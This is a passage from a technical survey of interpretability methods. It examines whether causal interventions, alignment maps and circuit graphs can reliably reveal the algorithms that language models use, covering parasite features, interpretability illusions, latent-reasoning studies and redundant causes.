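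Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have since replicated and extended the method, in work hosted on Neuronpedia. A LessWrong essay, *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits*, describes one way it can fail. In a small logical network with a known mechanism, the transcoder produced the right output but represented multi-step computations as sums of single steps. The penalty for using many features encouraged this. The essay also gives preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in real language models.

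Because of this failure, some of the apparent shortcut in the Dallas graph could be an artefact. Even if the model always used Texas as an intermediate step, the transcoder might represent part of the computation as a direct arrow from Dallas to Austin. This objection applies less to the answer "Sacramento", because it came from the original model.

### Reasoning in hidden steps

Some models reason in steps they never write down. The training method Coconut has a model feed its final hidden state back in as its next input instead of writing a word. CODI trains a model's hidden states to resemble those of a version that reasons in text. Both methods divide the computation into separate internal steps, so researchers can easily intervene on one step at a time.

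In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied models of up to 4 billion parameters that take six hidden steps. They set one step to zero, let the later steps run as usual and checked whether the answer changed. On GSM8K, it changed in about 10% to 20% of cases or more for several of the models. On multiple-choice commonsense questions, the figure was mostly below 10%. A middle step was often the most influential. So the hidden steps lie on a path to the answer, at least for some problems.

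To draw an influence graph, Li and colleagues zeroed step t and measured the effect at each later step s:

W(t, s) = average KL divergence between p_s before and p_s after zeroing step t

Here p_s is the model's probability distribution over the answer's tokens when it stops at step s, and KL divergence measures how far apart two distributions are. The diagrams from Li and colleagues show only the strongest arrow out of each step and leave out weak ones. For models that reasoned in text, most arrows joined neighbouring steps. For models that reasoned in hidden steps, many arrows skipped ahead, and in Coconut they often ran from an early step straight to the last. Li and colleagues call this non-local routing.

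The arrows measure total effects, not direct ones, because zeroing a step changes every step after it. An arrow can therefore skip a step even when the influence passed through it. Suppose each step in a strict chain doubles the value of the one before. Adding 1 to the first step adds 2 to the second and 4 to the third. The strongest arrow from the first step would go to the third, although all of its influence passes through the second. To measure the first step's direct effect on the third, a researcher would have to hold the second at its original value.

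The contrast with written reasoning still shows that the two kinds of model differ, but the difference could be in how disturbances grow rather than in how information travels. The arrows, like the rise in entropy in *KisMATH*, also can't show whether a step passes on a particular value. Li and colleagues add that zeroing a step may put the model in a state it would never normally reach.

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, ran a test closer to the Dallas swap. Moving the entire sequence of hidden steps from one problem into another changed only 2.5% of answers, while moving written reasoning in the same way changed 95.0%. Removing all the hidden steps changed only 10.7% of answers, which suggests the model usually gets its answer from the question.

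Chang and colleagues are more favourable, concluding that the hidden steps carry a transferable plan. They report that moving these steps from one problem to another shifted the model toward the other problem's answer 48.3% of the time, compared with 30.0% for written reasoning. But if shifts toward and away from that answer were equally likely, chance would give about 50%. They also changed 24.1% of answers by slightly adjusting an early step. Because they calculated the adjustment from the correct answer, this result shows that the step can influence the output, but not what the step normally contains.

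Hidden steps might also help by giving the model more time to compute. Wang (2026) considers this explanation in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, while arguing that hidden states are the best default place to study reasoning. Wang supports the explanation with evidence that, on some tasks, meaningless filler text keeps much of the benefit of written reasoning. Lost computing time alone can't explain Li and colleagues' results, because zeroing a step leaves the number of steps unchanged. Chang and colleagues removed all the steps, which removes both their content and the extra computation.

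### Causal Concept Graphs

Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, try to learn a graph of internal features statistically. They run GPT-2 Medium, a small language model from 2019, on reasoning questions and average its hidden states at layer 12 over each prompt. A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a vector into a few active features, describes each average with 13 of 256 possible features. They keep the 64 most frequently active features and look for a matrix W that predicts each feature from the others:

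C ≈ C·W

Each row of C holds the features for one prompt, and each non-zero entry of W is an arrow. Penalties discourage cycles and large numbers of arrows. The resulting graphs have 226 to 260 arrows.

Meherab and colleagues evaluate a graph by setting a feature to zero and calculating the average change in the features its arrows point to. Their Causal Fidelity Score divides this change for features with many outgoing arrows by the change for randomly chosen features. The average score was 5.65, compared with 1.03 when both sets of features were random.

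The score uses only the fitted equations and doesn't involve running GPT-2 again. In those equations, setting feature i to zero changes the prediction for feature j by exactly c_i × W_ij, the activity of feature i times the weight of the arrow from i to j. The score therefore compares features by the strength of their fitted arrows. It would also be high for a graph that described the data well but had nothing to do with how GPT-2 computes, so a high score doesn't show that the chosen features matter more to the model.

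The comparison with random features inflates the score further. Many random features have no outgoing arrows, so their effect is zero. The formula replaces effects below 0.001 with 0.001 and caps each ratio at 10. Suppose half of the random features had no outgoing arrows and the other half had the same effect as the chosen features. If the chosen features' effects were at least 0.01, the score would be 5.5. Meherab and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest drawing the random features only from those with outgoing arrows.

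The score doesn't confirm individual arrows either. These arrows can't represent one feature causing another within a single run, because all 64 features come from layer 12 and hidden states at one layer depend only on earlier layers. An arrow between two features can mean that one helps to predict the other, perhaps because both depend on something earlier.

To confirm an arrow, a researcher would need to change a feature in one layer of GPT-2 itself and check that a feature in a later layer changes by the predicted amount. Features with no path from the earlier one should stay the same. Lindsey and colleagues came closer to this test when they suppressed the Dallas features.

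## Why unrestricted matching fits any algorithm to any network

To find an algorithm inside a network, a researcher needs a translation between the network's internal states and the algorithm's variables. If any translation is allowed, a match is not evidence about the network. Philosophers encountered a version of this problem decades before researchers looked for algorithms in language models.

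### A rock that runs a program

In an early account of computation, the philosopher Hilary Putnam (1967) proposed that a physical system runs a program if its states can be mapped to the program's states so that their steps match. As Geiger, Harding and Icard describe, Putnam himself (1988) and John Searle (1992) later argued that such loose mappings make computation trivial.

Suppose a program alternates between two states, A and B, and a rock lies in the sun for four minutes. The rock gets warmer, so its physical state is different in each minute. If we label its states in the first and third minutes A and those in the second and fourth B, the rock goes through A, B, A, B, just as the program does. Other labels would match the rock to any other four-step program.

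These labels cover only what the rock did. The program also has a rule for what would have happened had it started in B, which nothing about the rock matches. David Chalmers (1996) therefore proposed a stricter requirement. The program's state must have several components, each component must correspond to its own part of the physical system, and those parts must influence one another as the program's rules specify, even in situations that never arise. Unlike the rock, a calculator with a register for each quantity can meet this requirement.

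Causal abstraction has a similar requirement and tests it with interventions. A theorem by Sutter and colleagues shows that even this requirement is too weak if researchers may define the parts however they like. Sutter and colleagues don't discuss the philosophical debate, but Geiger, Harding and Icard read the theorem as a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's or Searle's.

### The theorem

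The theorem concerns alignment maps, the invertible functions that re-describe hidden states. Under five assumptions, for any algorithm and any network, some alignment map makes every interchange intervention come out as the algorithm predicts. This includes swaps of several variables at once, and swaps that use states from runs in which somebody had already made a swap. The assumptions are:

- The possible inputs form a list, even if the list is infinite. Texts do, because they are finite sequences from a finite vocabulary.
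- Different inputs produce different hidden states at every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some hidden state that would produce it.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the correct answer to every input.

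The last assumption means "any algorithm" covers only algorithms that solve the same task. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, satisfies the second assumption with probability 1 when its weights are random and its numbers have unlimited precision. The third can fail if the vocabulary is too large for the hidden state, though they cite evidence that language models can usually produce every token.

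The first step of the proof covers the hidden states that occur in ordinary runs. These states can also be put in a list, and there are far more real numbers than items on any list, so the map can give each state its own code number in every coordinate. Any one coordinate then identifies the whole input, and a lookup table can turn its code into the value of whichever variable the researcher has assigned to that coordinate.

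A swap combines codes from different runs, usually in a way that no ordinary run produces. The map must turn this combination back into a hidden state, but nothing so far determines which one. Whoever builds the map can therefore choose a hidden state that leads to the answer the algorithm predicts, and the third assumption guarantees that one exists. Small changes to that state don't change the answer, so there are always enough unused hidden states to keep the map invertible.

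In the scores problem, suppose the network never computes the second-period score and simply multiplies the first-period score by 2.25. The map has one coordinate for the second-period score and one spare:

| Run | Code for second-period score | Spare code | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-period score of 4 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 9 |
| First-period score of 8 | 0.77 | 0.18 | 18 |
| First run with the second run's code swapped in | 0.77 | 0.52 | 14 |

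The code 0.77 belongs to a problem whose second-period score is 10, and 0.52 to one whose first-period score is 4. The algorithm would add the scores, so the mapmaker sends the pair (0.77, 0.52) to a hidden state at which the network answers 14. The swap succeeds because the mapmaker added the scores when choosing that hidden state.

A different map would match the same network to an algorithm that doubles the first-period score and then adds the increase. Under this algorithm, swapping in the doubled score from the second run should give 16 + 1 = 17, so the map would send the new combination to a hidden state at which the network outputs 17.

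Unlike the labels on the rock, such a map supports real interventions, because the network gives the predicted answer after the swap. But if researchers allow any map, every model that meets the assumptions implements the dependency graph of o3's solution to a problem, along with the graph of every other correct method. On that reading, the conclusion of *KisMATH* would be true of these models but almost uninformative.

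### Matching algorithms to untrained networks

The theorem guarantees that a map exists but not that anyone can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to learn maps of increasing flexibility. The simplest left the neurons unchanged, and the next applied a linear map, as in distributed alignment search. The most flexible was a reversible neural network, in which every step can be undone. Adding layers to this network increased its flexibility.

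The first experiment used the three-layer network that compares pairs. With linear maps, interchange accuracy had dropped by the third layer, but with a ten-layer reversible map it was close to perfect in every layer. The apparent finding that the comparisons sit in the early layers therefore depends on the choice of map.

This doesn't show that the third layer holds the two comparisons, because the most flexible map also did well on an untrained network, which hadn't learned to make them. In that network's first layer, the map scored more than 80% for the algorithm that makes both comparisons, where swaps with no effect would score about 50%. As training progressed, simpler maps became good enough.

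Sutter and colleagues could not match one algorithm in practice. It stores the identity of the first object and then computes the answer in a single step, and its accuracy stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. Further experiments suggested that the hidden states contained the first object's identity, and they attribute the failure to the limited capacity of their reversible network. A test with a limited map can therefore reject some algorithms, but a rejection may be due to the map's limits as much as to the network's computation.

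The next experiments used language models and a task called indirect object identification. Given a text such as "Ana and Ben found a mango. Ben gave it to", the model should continue with "Ana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names follow the pattern ABAB or ABBA. It answers with the second name for ABAB and the first name for ABBA.

Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, swapping states at the middle layer. Only the 160-million and 410-million-parameter models learned the task. Yet with a flexible map, interchange accuracy was 100% for untrained models of every size. Untrained models violate the assumption that the network solves the task, but interchange accuracy measures only the answers given after swaps, and a flexible map can make those answers correct.

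The two smallest models matched the algorithm less well after training than before. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late in training, the hidden states of small models concentrate in a few directions, which makes it harder for the map to extract information from those states.

They also followed the largest model through training. It began to learn the task around step 3,000, but an eight-layer reversible map scored nearly 100% at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers reached that level only later. Linear maps came close to that level only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance.

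The flexible maps worked on sentences outside their training data, so they had not just memorised each swap. But they failed when the test sentences used new names. This is a serious weakness if the variable is supposed to record a pattern that doesn't depend on particular names. One proposed criterion for taking a match seriously is whether it extends to new cases.

### What could justify a linear map

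One remedy is to restrict the maps, for example to rotations. A rotation preserves the distances between hidden states, so it can't give each one an arbitrary code. It also has a fixed number of adjustable angles, d(d − 1)/2 for a hidden state of d numbers. But that number grows from 120 when d is 16 to 523,776 when d is 1,024, so even rotations can produce false matches in large networks.

A restriction also needs a reason other than convenience. One reason to allow only linear maps is that a network's layers begin by taking weighted sums of their inputs. The next layer can directly use a variable that is available through a weighted sum, whereas a variable that only a ten-layer network can extract may be of no use to the model. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention a similar argument in neuroscience, where researchers often look for linear relations between brain activity and the variables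 of a computational model. But neuroscientists disagree about whether linear maps are too permissive or too restrictive, and a network can also combine several layers to read a variable stored non-linearly.

In the Pythia experiments, linear maps distinguished a model that could do the task from one that couldn't, but the most flexible maps did not. Sutter and colleagues think this intuitively favours the linear representation hypothesis, but say they can't argue this formally. They also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so the map itself may supply part of the solution.

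"The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma" finds no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity without some assumption about how networks store information. This is the dilemma in its title. Researchers who use probes faced the same trade-off and never agreed on how to settle it.

### Are neurons the natural coordinates?

Researchers would have less freedom in matching an algorithm to a network if the network's structure determined which coordinates to use. Individual neurons are plausible coordinates, at least inside an MLP, because the network applies a non-linear function to each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons' values beforehand would change the result. There is less reason to prefer one set of coordinates for the hidden states passed between layers, because adjusting the surrounding weights can largely cancel a rotation.

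For years the main objection was that single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons because the concepts rarely occur together. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), an essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, disputes this. In passages quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *I Can See Everything* (2026), Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, often with small related offshoots. About 7% more have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

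Cammarata thinks many apparent mixtures arise when a neuron's meaning branches out in training. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another, in an image model, had become a standard example of an arbitrary mixture because it responded to both cats and cars. According to the Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026), Cammarata now says this neuron detects pointed shapes. The neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

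These negative cases matter because a flexible description creates the same problem as a flexible map. An inventive reader who sees enough examples can often find something the examples have in common. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay is too loose about what counts as a single meaning, as IBTimes UK reports in *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026). In a fair test, one person would write a description and another would use it to predict which new inputs activate the neuron. Descriptions written for random mixtures of two neurons' examples would provide a baseline.

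The improvement over earlier work is also hard to measure. In 2023 Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, and now says that about 70% of neurons in a sample of 500 have one main meaning. The 90% figure comes from a much larger model, and Mowshowitz warns against comparing the two directly.

Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once, though it might still contribute different concepts at different times. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* takes the older view that a neuron's activity contributes to several features of the computation, in ways that depend on the context.

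Interventions give more direct evidence about what neurons do. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features of a sparse autoencoder. On a standard test of subject-verb agreement, a circuit of about 100 neurons was enough to control the model's behaviour. This task is much simpler than following a dependency graph, but the result shows that researchers can sometimes find a working circuit without first learning new coordinates.

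Even if nearly every neuron has one meaning, researchers must still decide which neurons to group into a variable and how to translate their combined activity. Nanda also worries, according to the Hindustan Times, that understanding part of what each neuron does may not reveal what neurons do together. In the small network that compared pairs, groups of neurons matched the two comparisons less well than a rotation did. But Cammarata argues that larger models learn narrower neurons, so the small network may be a poor guide to language models. Neurons can narrow the choice of map, but researchers have not yet shown that neurons are the right coordinates for multi-step reasoning.

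### Implementation without explanation

Geiger, Harding and Icard reply differently. They are willing to say that a network implements every algorithm that some map can match to it, but deny that every implementation explains what the network does.

Their example is the circuit for comparing pairs that never separately computes whether the second pair matches. Call its variable for the first pair D₁ and its variable for the final answer D₂. The obvious algorithm instead has a variable for each comparison, B₁ and B₂. To match the two, a researcher keeps D₁ as B₁ and replaces D₂ with a new coordinate that records whether D₁ and D₂ are equal. With 1 for "match" or "yes" and 0 for "no match" or "no", the values are:

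| B₁ | B₂ | D₁ | D₂ | 1 if D₁ = D₂, otherwise 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last column equals B₂ in every row. The re-description is also invertible, so it loses no information. In the new coordinates, the circuit implements an algorithm with a step it did not appear to perform in the original ones.

The interventions show how contrived this is. To change B₁ without changing B₂, a researcher has to change D₁ and flip D₂. The output doesn't depend on D₁, so the whole effect of "changing B₁" comes from flipping D₂, which is already the answer. To hold B₁ at "match" for every input, the researcher would have to rewrite the function that computes D₂ so that it compared only the last two objects.

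A restriction to linear maps would rule this match out. Suppose a linear map gave the circuit a coordinate u for B₁ and a coordinate v for B₂. D₂ would then equal p·u + q·v, apart from a constant, for some fixed p and q. Suppose also that the circuit answers "yes" when this sum is above a threshold t. Writing u₁ and v₁ for values that mean "match", and u₀ and v₀ for values that mean "no match", the algorithm requires:

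- p·u₁ + q·v₁ > t and p·u₀ + q·v₀ > t, because the answer is "yes" when the comparisons agree
- p·u₁ + q·v₀ ≤ t and p·u₀ + q·v₁ ≤ t, because the answer is "no" when they differ

The first two expressions sum to more than 2t, and the other two sum to at most 2t. But the two sums are equal, so no linear map can meet all four conditions. The non-linear map succeeds because it performs the missing comparison itself.

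Geiger, Harding and Icard nevertheless find no fault with the match if explaining a system means knowing what would happen under various interventions. The map provides that knowledge, and it lets a researcher change one variable of the algorithm while leaving the others as they were. They doubt that anyone could ask for more when explaining a fixed set of answers from one unchanging system. One could demand that the parts be natural, or that they have a meaning established on other grounds, but they point out that such demands go beyond this view of explanation.

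Researchers usually also want to predict how a system will handle new inputs or respond to further training. A map built around known cases doesn't help with either, so Geiger, Harding and Icard look for variables that are native to how the system works. They expect the right restriction on maps to differ between brains and artificial networks, and between kinds of task. If so, a good argument for linear maps in one model may not apply to another.

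## Interventions that find false structure or miss real structure

Requiring alignment maps to be linear rules out the most contrived matches between networks and algorithms, but a swap can still give the predicted answer for the wrong reason. Researchers can also miss real structure when they remove something the model uses and its answers don't change.

### Joining two unrelated directions

A model that has learned English grammar continues both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" with "is", because both subjects are singular and gender shouldn't affect the verb. But *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found linear maps that make gender appear to affect it. Using such a map to swap the supposed gender variable from the second sentence into the first shifted the model toward "are".

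They call a false variable of this kind a parasite feature. It combines two directions in the hidden state, discriminative and steering, that are unrelated when the model runs normally. The discriminative direction separates the inputs, here by gender. Moving the hidden state along the steering direction changes the output, here from singular to plural verbs.

Suppose a hidden state has a gender coordinate, which later layers ignore, and a number coordinate. Gender is −2 for masculine subjects and 2 for feminine ones. Number is −1 for singular subjects, and the model writes "are" if it is above 0. A researcher swaps the direction that runs diagonally between the two coordinates. This changes both coordinates by the same amount, half of the combined difference between source and base:

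| State | Gender | Number | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base ("The man") | −2 | −1 | is |
| Source ("The woman") | 2 | −1 | is |
| Base after a swap along the diagonal | 0 | 1 | are |
| Base after a swap of both coordinates | 2 | −1 | is |

The diagonal swap turns a difference in gender into a change in number. Swapping both coordinates in full doesn't affect the verb, because the two sentences don't differ in number.

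Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can create such a match under three conditions:

- One direction separates the two kinds of input by a clear margin.
- Moving far enough along another direction, not parallel to it, reliably produces one output or the other.
- Inputs of the same kind lie close together along the separating direction, compared with how far the hidden states are from the point where the output changes.

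The third condition matters because a linear map can amplify differences. If gender were only −0.5 or 0.5, the diagonal swap would raise number to −0.5 and the verb would stay singular. A linear map could make the shift four times as large, enough to produce "are". But it would also amplify small differences between feminine subjects, and these must not change the verb. A rotation can't amplify differences, so the rotation version of the theorem requires a wider separation between the two kinds of input.

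None of these conditions requires the model to connect the two directions. In the experiments, Sutter and colleagues used a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of two coordinates. This usually worked better than a rotation alone, but in GPT-2 Medium the two methods worked about equally well. The rotation shifted the odds between singular and plural verbs by a factor of about 13 at its best layer.

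### A carry that addition doesn't seem to need

That parasite feature is harmless because nobody would propose that gender controls verb number. Sutter and colleagues also found a parasite feature that a researcher could easily mistake for a real variable. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers almost perfectly, and a natural hypothesis is that it computes a carry when the last digits sum to more than 9. A researcher can test this by taking 27 + 64 = 91, which needs a carry, and swapping in the carry value from 18 + 11 = 29, which doesn't. If the hypothesis is right, the model should answer 81.

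Rotations could not isolate a carry, but the slightly more flexible map found a two-dimensional subspace in which swaps reliably gave the predicted answers. Sutter and colleagues removed this subspace from the hidden state at layer 20. The model still got 98.8% of ordinary additions right, compared with 99.1% when untouched and an average of 99.12% after they removed random subspaces of the same size. Of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, 45 produce a carry, so a model that treated every carry as 0 would make far more errors than this.

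They also propose a geometric check, in which they moved problems to points throughout the two-dimensional subspace and recorded how the answers changed. If the subspace held a carry that the model used, moving a problem without a carry to where problems with a carry normally lie should add 10 to its answer. Instead, the answers stayed the same throughout the region containing both kinds of problem. They rose or fell by 10 when the researchers moved the problems out of this region along the steering direction, which is perpendicular to the direction that separates the two kinds. By contrast, when Sutter and colleagues mapped the real relation between a subject's number and its verb, singular and plural subjects lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs, respectively.

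Another experiment kept the carry as the separating variable but trained the map to change the answer by a number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. Every version succeeded on at least 96.6% of swaps. No sensible addition algorithm adds 7 when there is a carry, so the original success is little evidence that the model uses this subspace to add 10. This experiment is more convincing than the removal experiment because models can compensate for missing parts, as Sutter and colleagues acknowledge.

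The model might still use a carry that it stores in a non-linear form. The two directions are also harder to call unrelated here than with gender and verb number, because a carry should affect the tens digit. The argument therefore depends on the experiments rather than on what the variables mean.

### The dispute over interpretability illusions

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had already described a narrower version of the problem, which they called an interpretability illusion. In their version, the separating direction has no effect on later layers, and the steering direction is dormant, meaning it hardly varies on normal inputs.

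The paper illustrates this with a network that copies its input x. Its three hidden units are h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. For an input of 1, the hidden state is (1, 0, 1). If a researcher replaces the value along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ with the value from a run with an input of 5, the hidden state becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output becomes 2×2 + 1 = 5. The swap appears to have replaced the stored input, even though h₁ does not affect the output and h₂ is always 0 without an intervention.

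Makelov and colleagues then looked for the illusion in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification, the task of continuing "Ben gave it to" with "Ana". Each MLP expands the model's hidden state to 3,072 numbers and then compresses the result to 768, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions of the larger vector have no effect on the MLP's output. They used distributed alignment search to find one direction in a middle MLP that seemed to encode the order of the names. Swapping the MLP's state along this direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7% on average. The reduction was only 13.5% when they left out the part of the direction that has no effect on the MLP's output. Swapping the MLP's entire state slightly strengthened the preference.

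The same method found a much better candidate in the hidden state passed between layers. Swapping along that direction reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough to reverse it on average. When the unread part was removed in a comparable way, the reduction was still 127.5%. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend searching in these hidden states, which all information at a position must pass through.

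Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They say well-supported examples would be "interesting evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". They mainly object that a genuine direction can also have a component that has no effect on later layers. In the copying network, h₃ carries the signal, but raising h₃ by 2 and lowering h₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged. When Wu and colleagues removed the component of the h₃ direction that has no effect, the swap from 5 into 1 gave an output of only 1.8.

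That figure depends on whether the direction is rescaled after the ignored part is removed. Removing that part shortens the direction, which weakens the swap. Restoring the direction to unit length gives an output of 5 again, although Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the loss larger. The supposedly illusory direction also gives 5 after the same treatment, so this test can't distinguish the two directions in the copying network. This weakens the counterexample but doesn't show that the test works.

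Wu and colleagues' objections to the evidence from GPT-2 are stronger. Swapping along the MLP direction changed the model's choice of name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. The average preference for the correct name can fall by a large percentage without changing any answer. For example, if the probability of the correct name fell from 50.5% to 50.25%, the preference would fall by about 50%. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that several parts of a model often contribute to one signal, so three parts with effects of this size could change the answer together. In another experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues learned each direction from a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may do nothing more general than return the source's answer.

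Part of the disagreement is about what would make a variable real. Makelov and colleagues say they have no definition of a true mechanistic explanation. The MLP might contain two real signals about name order that cancel out, and the swap might change only one of them. They think this is unlikely because directions like the one they swapped should exist in almost any MLP between two parts of a model that communicate. They also found even stronger ones after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. This makes it doubtful that the trained MLP had learned a variable for name order.

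Sutter and colleagues ask whether the model normally connects the two directions, rather than whether later layers can read a direction. This seems a better criterion, since a model may use gender elsewhere even though gender doesn't control the verb. But they define "causally independent" only informally, so borderline cases remain unresolved.

### States the model never reaches

Any swap combines parts of two hidden states, and the result may be unlike anything the model produces on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a geometric example. If normal states fill a circle of radius 1, both (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), outside the circle. They also tested three common kinds of intervention on trained networks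 and found that all three shifted hidden states away from their normal distribution.

Such a shift is harmless for many purposes if later layers ignore it, but it is a problem if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on normal inputs. Grant and colleagues construct a network with a unit that is active only when h₁ + h₂ is greater than h₃ + h₄, which never happens on normal inputs from either class, A or B. To turn a class B state, (0, 0, 1, 0), into class A, a researcher adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The result, (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), activates the unit, which alone makes the network answer A. The researcher predicted this answer, but the network produces it through a pathway it never uses on normal inputs.

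Parasite features can be harder to detect because the steering direction may be active on other inputs. In the "man" and "woman" example, the swap raises the number coordinate to 1, a value that plural subjects could produce normally. Sutter and colleagues note that the model may therefore reach a swapped state without intervention, but only from other inputs.

### Removing a cause without changing the effect

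*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses a standard example of overdetermination, in which several causes are each sufficient for the same effect. Two people throw rocks at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at once. Either rock would have broken the bottle, so it would still break without one of them. In preemption, one cause produces the effect and a backup would have produced it otherwise, as when the second rock arrives just after the first has broken the bottle.

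Both problems can arise in a network. Suppose a model answers 9 in the scores problem if its support for 9 is above 5. In the redundant version, two components each supply 10 units of support, but the total can't exceed 10. In the backup version, the first component supplies 10 units, and the second supplies 8 only if the first is missing.

| Components removed | Support, redundant version | Support, backup version |
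|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| First | 10 | 8 |
| Second | 10 | 10 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Removing either component alone leaves the answer unchanged. In the redundant version, a researcher who removes one component at a time would conclude that neither matters. In the backup version, measuring support would reveal the first component but not the second.

Language models do have backups. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer is removed, another can compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so might have made the models robust to missing parts. The paper also found that late MLP layers tend to lower the probability of the model's most likely next token. If they lower it less when a removal has already reduced support for that token, the removal's effect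 could look smaller than it is. Later work on compensation includes *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) and *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026).

Evidence for simultaneous overdetermination is weaker. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated it in a large language model, and that the effects of causes in networks usually add up, so removing one cause has some measurable effect. But researchers often discard components whose effects fall below a threshold, so even a partly redundant cause can be left out of the final diagram.

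A researcher can also miss a real step by looking only at its effect on the final output. Mueller gives the example of a hiker who sees a falling boulder, ducks and survives. The boulder makes the hiker duck, and ducking saves the hiker, but the hiker would also have survived if no boulder had fallen. Similarly, one model component can affect a second, and the second can affect the answer, without the first having any overall effect on the answer.

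Earlier researchers found a feature in the small language model Pythia 70M that helps continue numbered lists, but their diagram showed nothing influencing it. When Mueller measured effects on this feature instead of on the model's output, the new diagram showed earlier features that detect individual numbers, then lists of numbers, and then increasing sequences. Research on reasoning graphs therefore needs to test each arrow separately.

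### Checks for each error

After a successful swap, a researcher can test whether the swapped state is necessary by removing it and comparing the damage with that from removing random parts of the same size. The researcher should also check which errors appear. If a subspace holds the carry, removing it should mainly affect the tens digit in problems that need a carry. If nothing changes, the state may be unnecessary, or something else may have compensated. Removing the state together with possible backups can help distinguish these possibilities. For the carry in Llama, a researcher could look for backups at other layers and positions and remove them along with the subspace.

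Testing every combination is impractical. A model with 144 attention heads has 10,296 pairs, and many more groups of three or more. Mueller suggests building up groups one component at a time, and activating components on inputs where they are normally inactive. In the redundant version above, activating either component in a problem with a different answer would raise support for the answer 9 to 10. But activating parasite features also produces their effects, so this method finds missed causes but may also add false ones.

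The experiment that changed sums by 1 to 9 suggests a control for that risk. A researcher can train a second map, as flexible as the original, to produce an effect that the proposed algorithm rules out. In the scores problem, the researcher could train it so that swapping the second-period score gives totals that are 3 too high. If the second map does as well as the original, the original's success is little evidence about the model.

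Testing on inputs that weren't used to learn the map can show whether a direction works only for particular examples, as Wu and colleagues suspect of the factual-recall directions. Such tests are not enough to exclude parasite features. The maps for the carry worked on new additions. In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues made the topic of a review, food or entertainment, appear to control whether Llama judged the review positive or negative, and this worked even with nouns and adjectives that weren't used to train the map. Searching in the hidden states passed between layers, as Makelov and colleagues recommend, doesn't exclude parasite features either, since Sutter and colleagues found theirs there.

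Finally, a researcher can check whether swapped states stay within the normal range. Grant and colleagues add a penalty that pulls each swapped state toward the average of normal states with the same values of the algorithm's variables. In a small artificial task, the penalty brought swapped states closer to normal ones, reducing the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, without lowering interchange accuracy. The maps also worked better on groups of examples they had not been trained on. Grant and colleagues warn that staying closer to normal states reduces the risk of activating hidden pathways but doesn't eliminate it.

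This check needs normal examples of the combination that a swap creates, but the most informative swaps often create unusual combinations. In the scores problem, if the increase is always 25%, a first-period score of 4 never occurs with a second-period score of 10. A researcher could get normal examples by including problems with an increase of 150%, which takes 4 to 10.

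## How many structures fit the same evidence

Two different structures might both pass all of these checks. If they predict the same result for every available experiment, we can't tell them apart by collecting more data. Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability.

### Identifiability

Suppose we know only that a team scored 9 points over two periods. The scores could be 4 and 5, 3 and 6, or any other pair that adds up to 9. If we also assume that the team scored 25% more in the second period than in the first, the scores must be 4 and 5. This assumption makes the scores identifiable.

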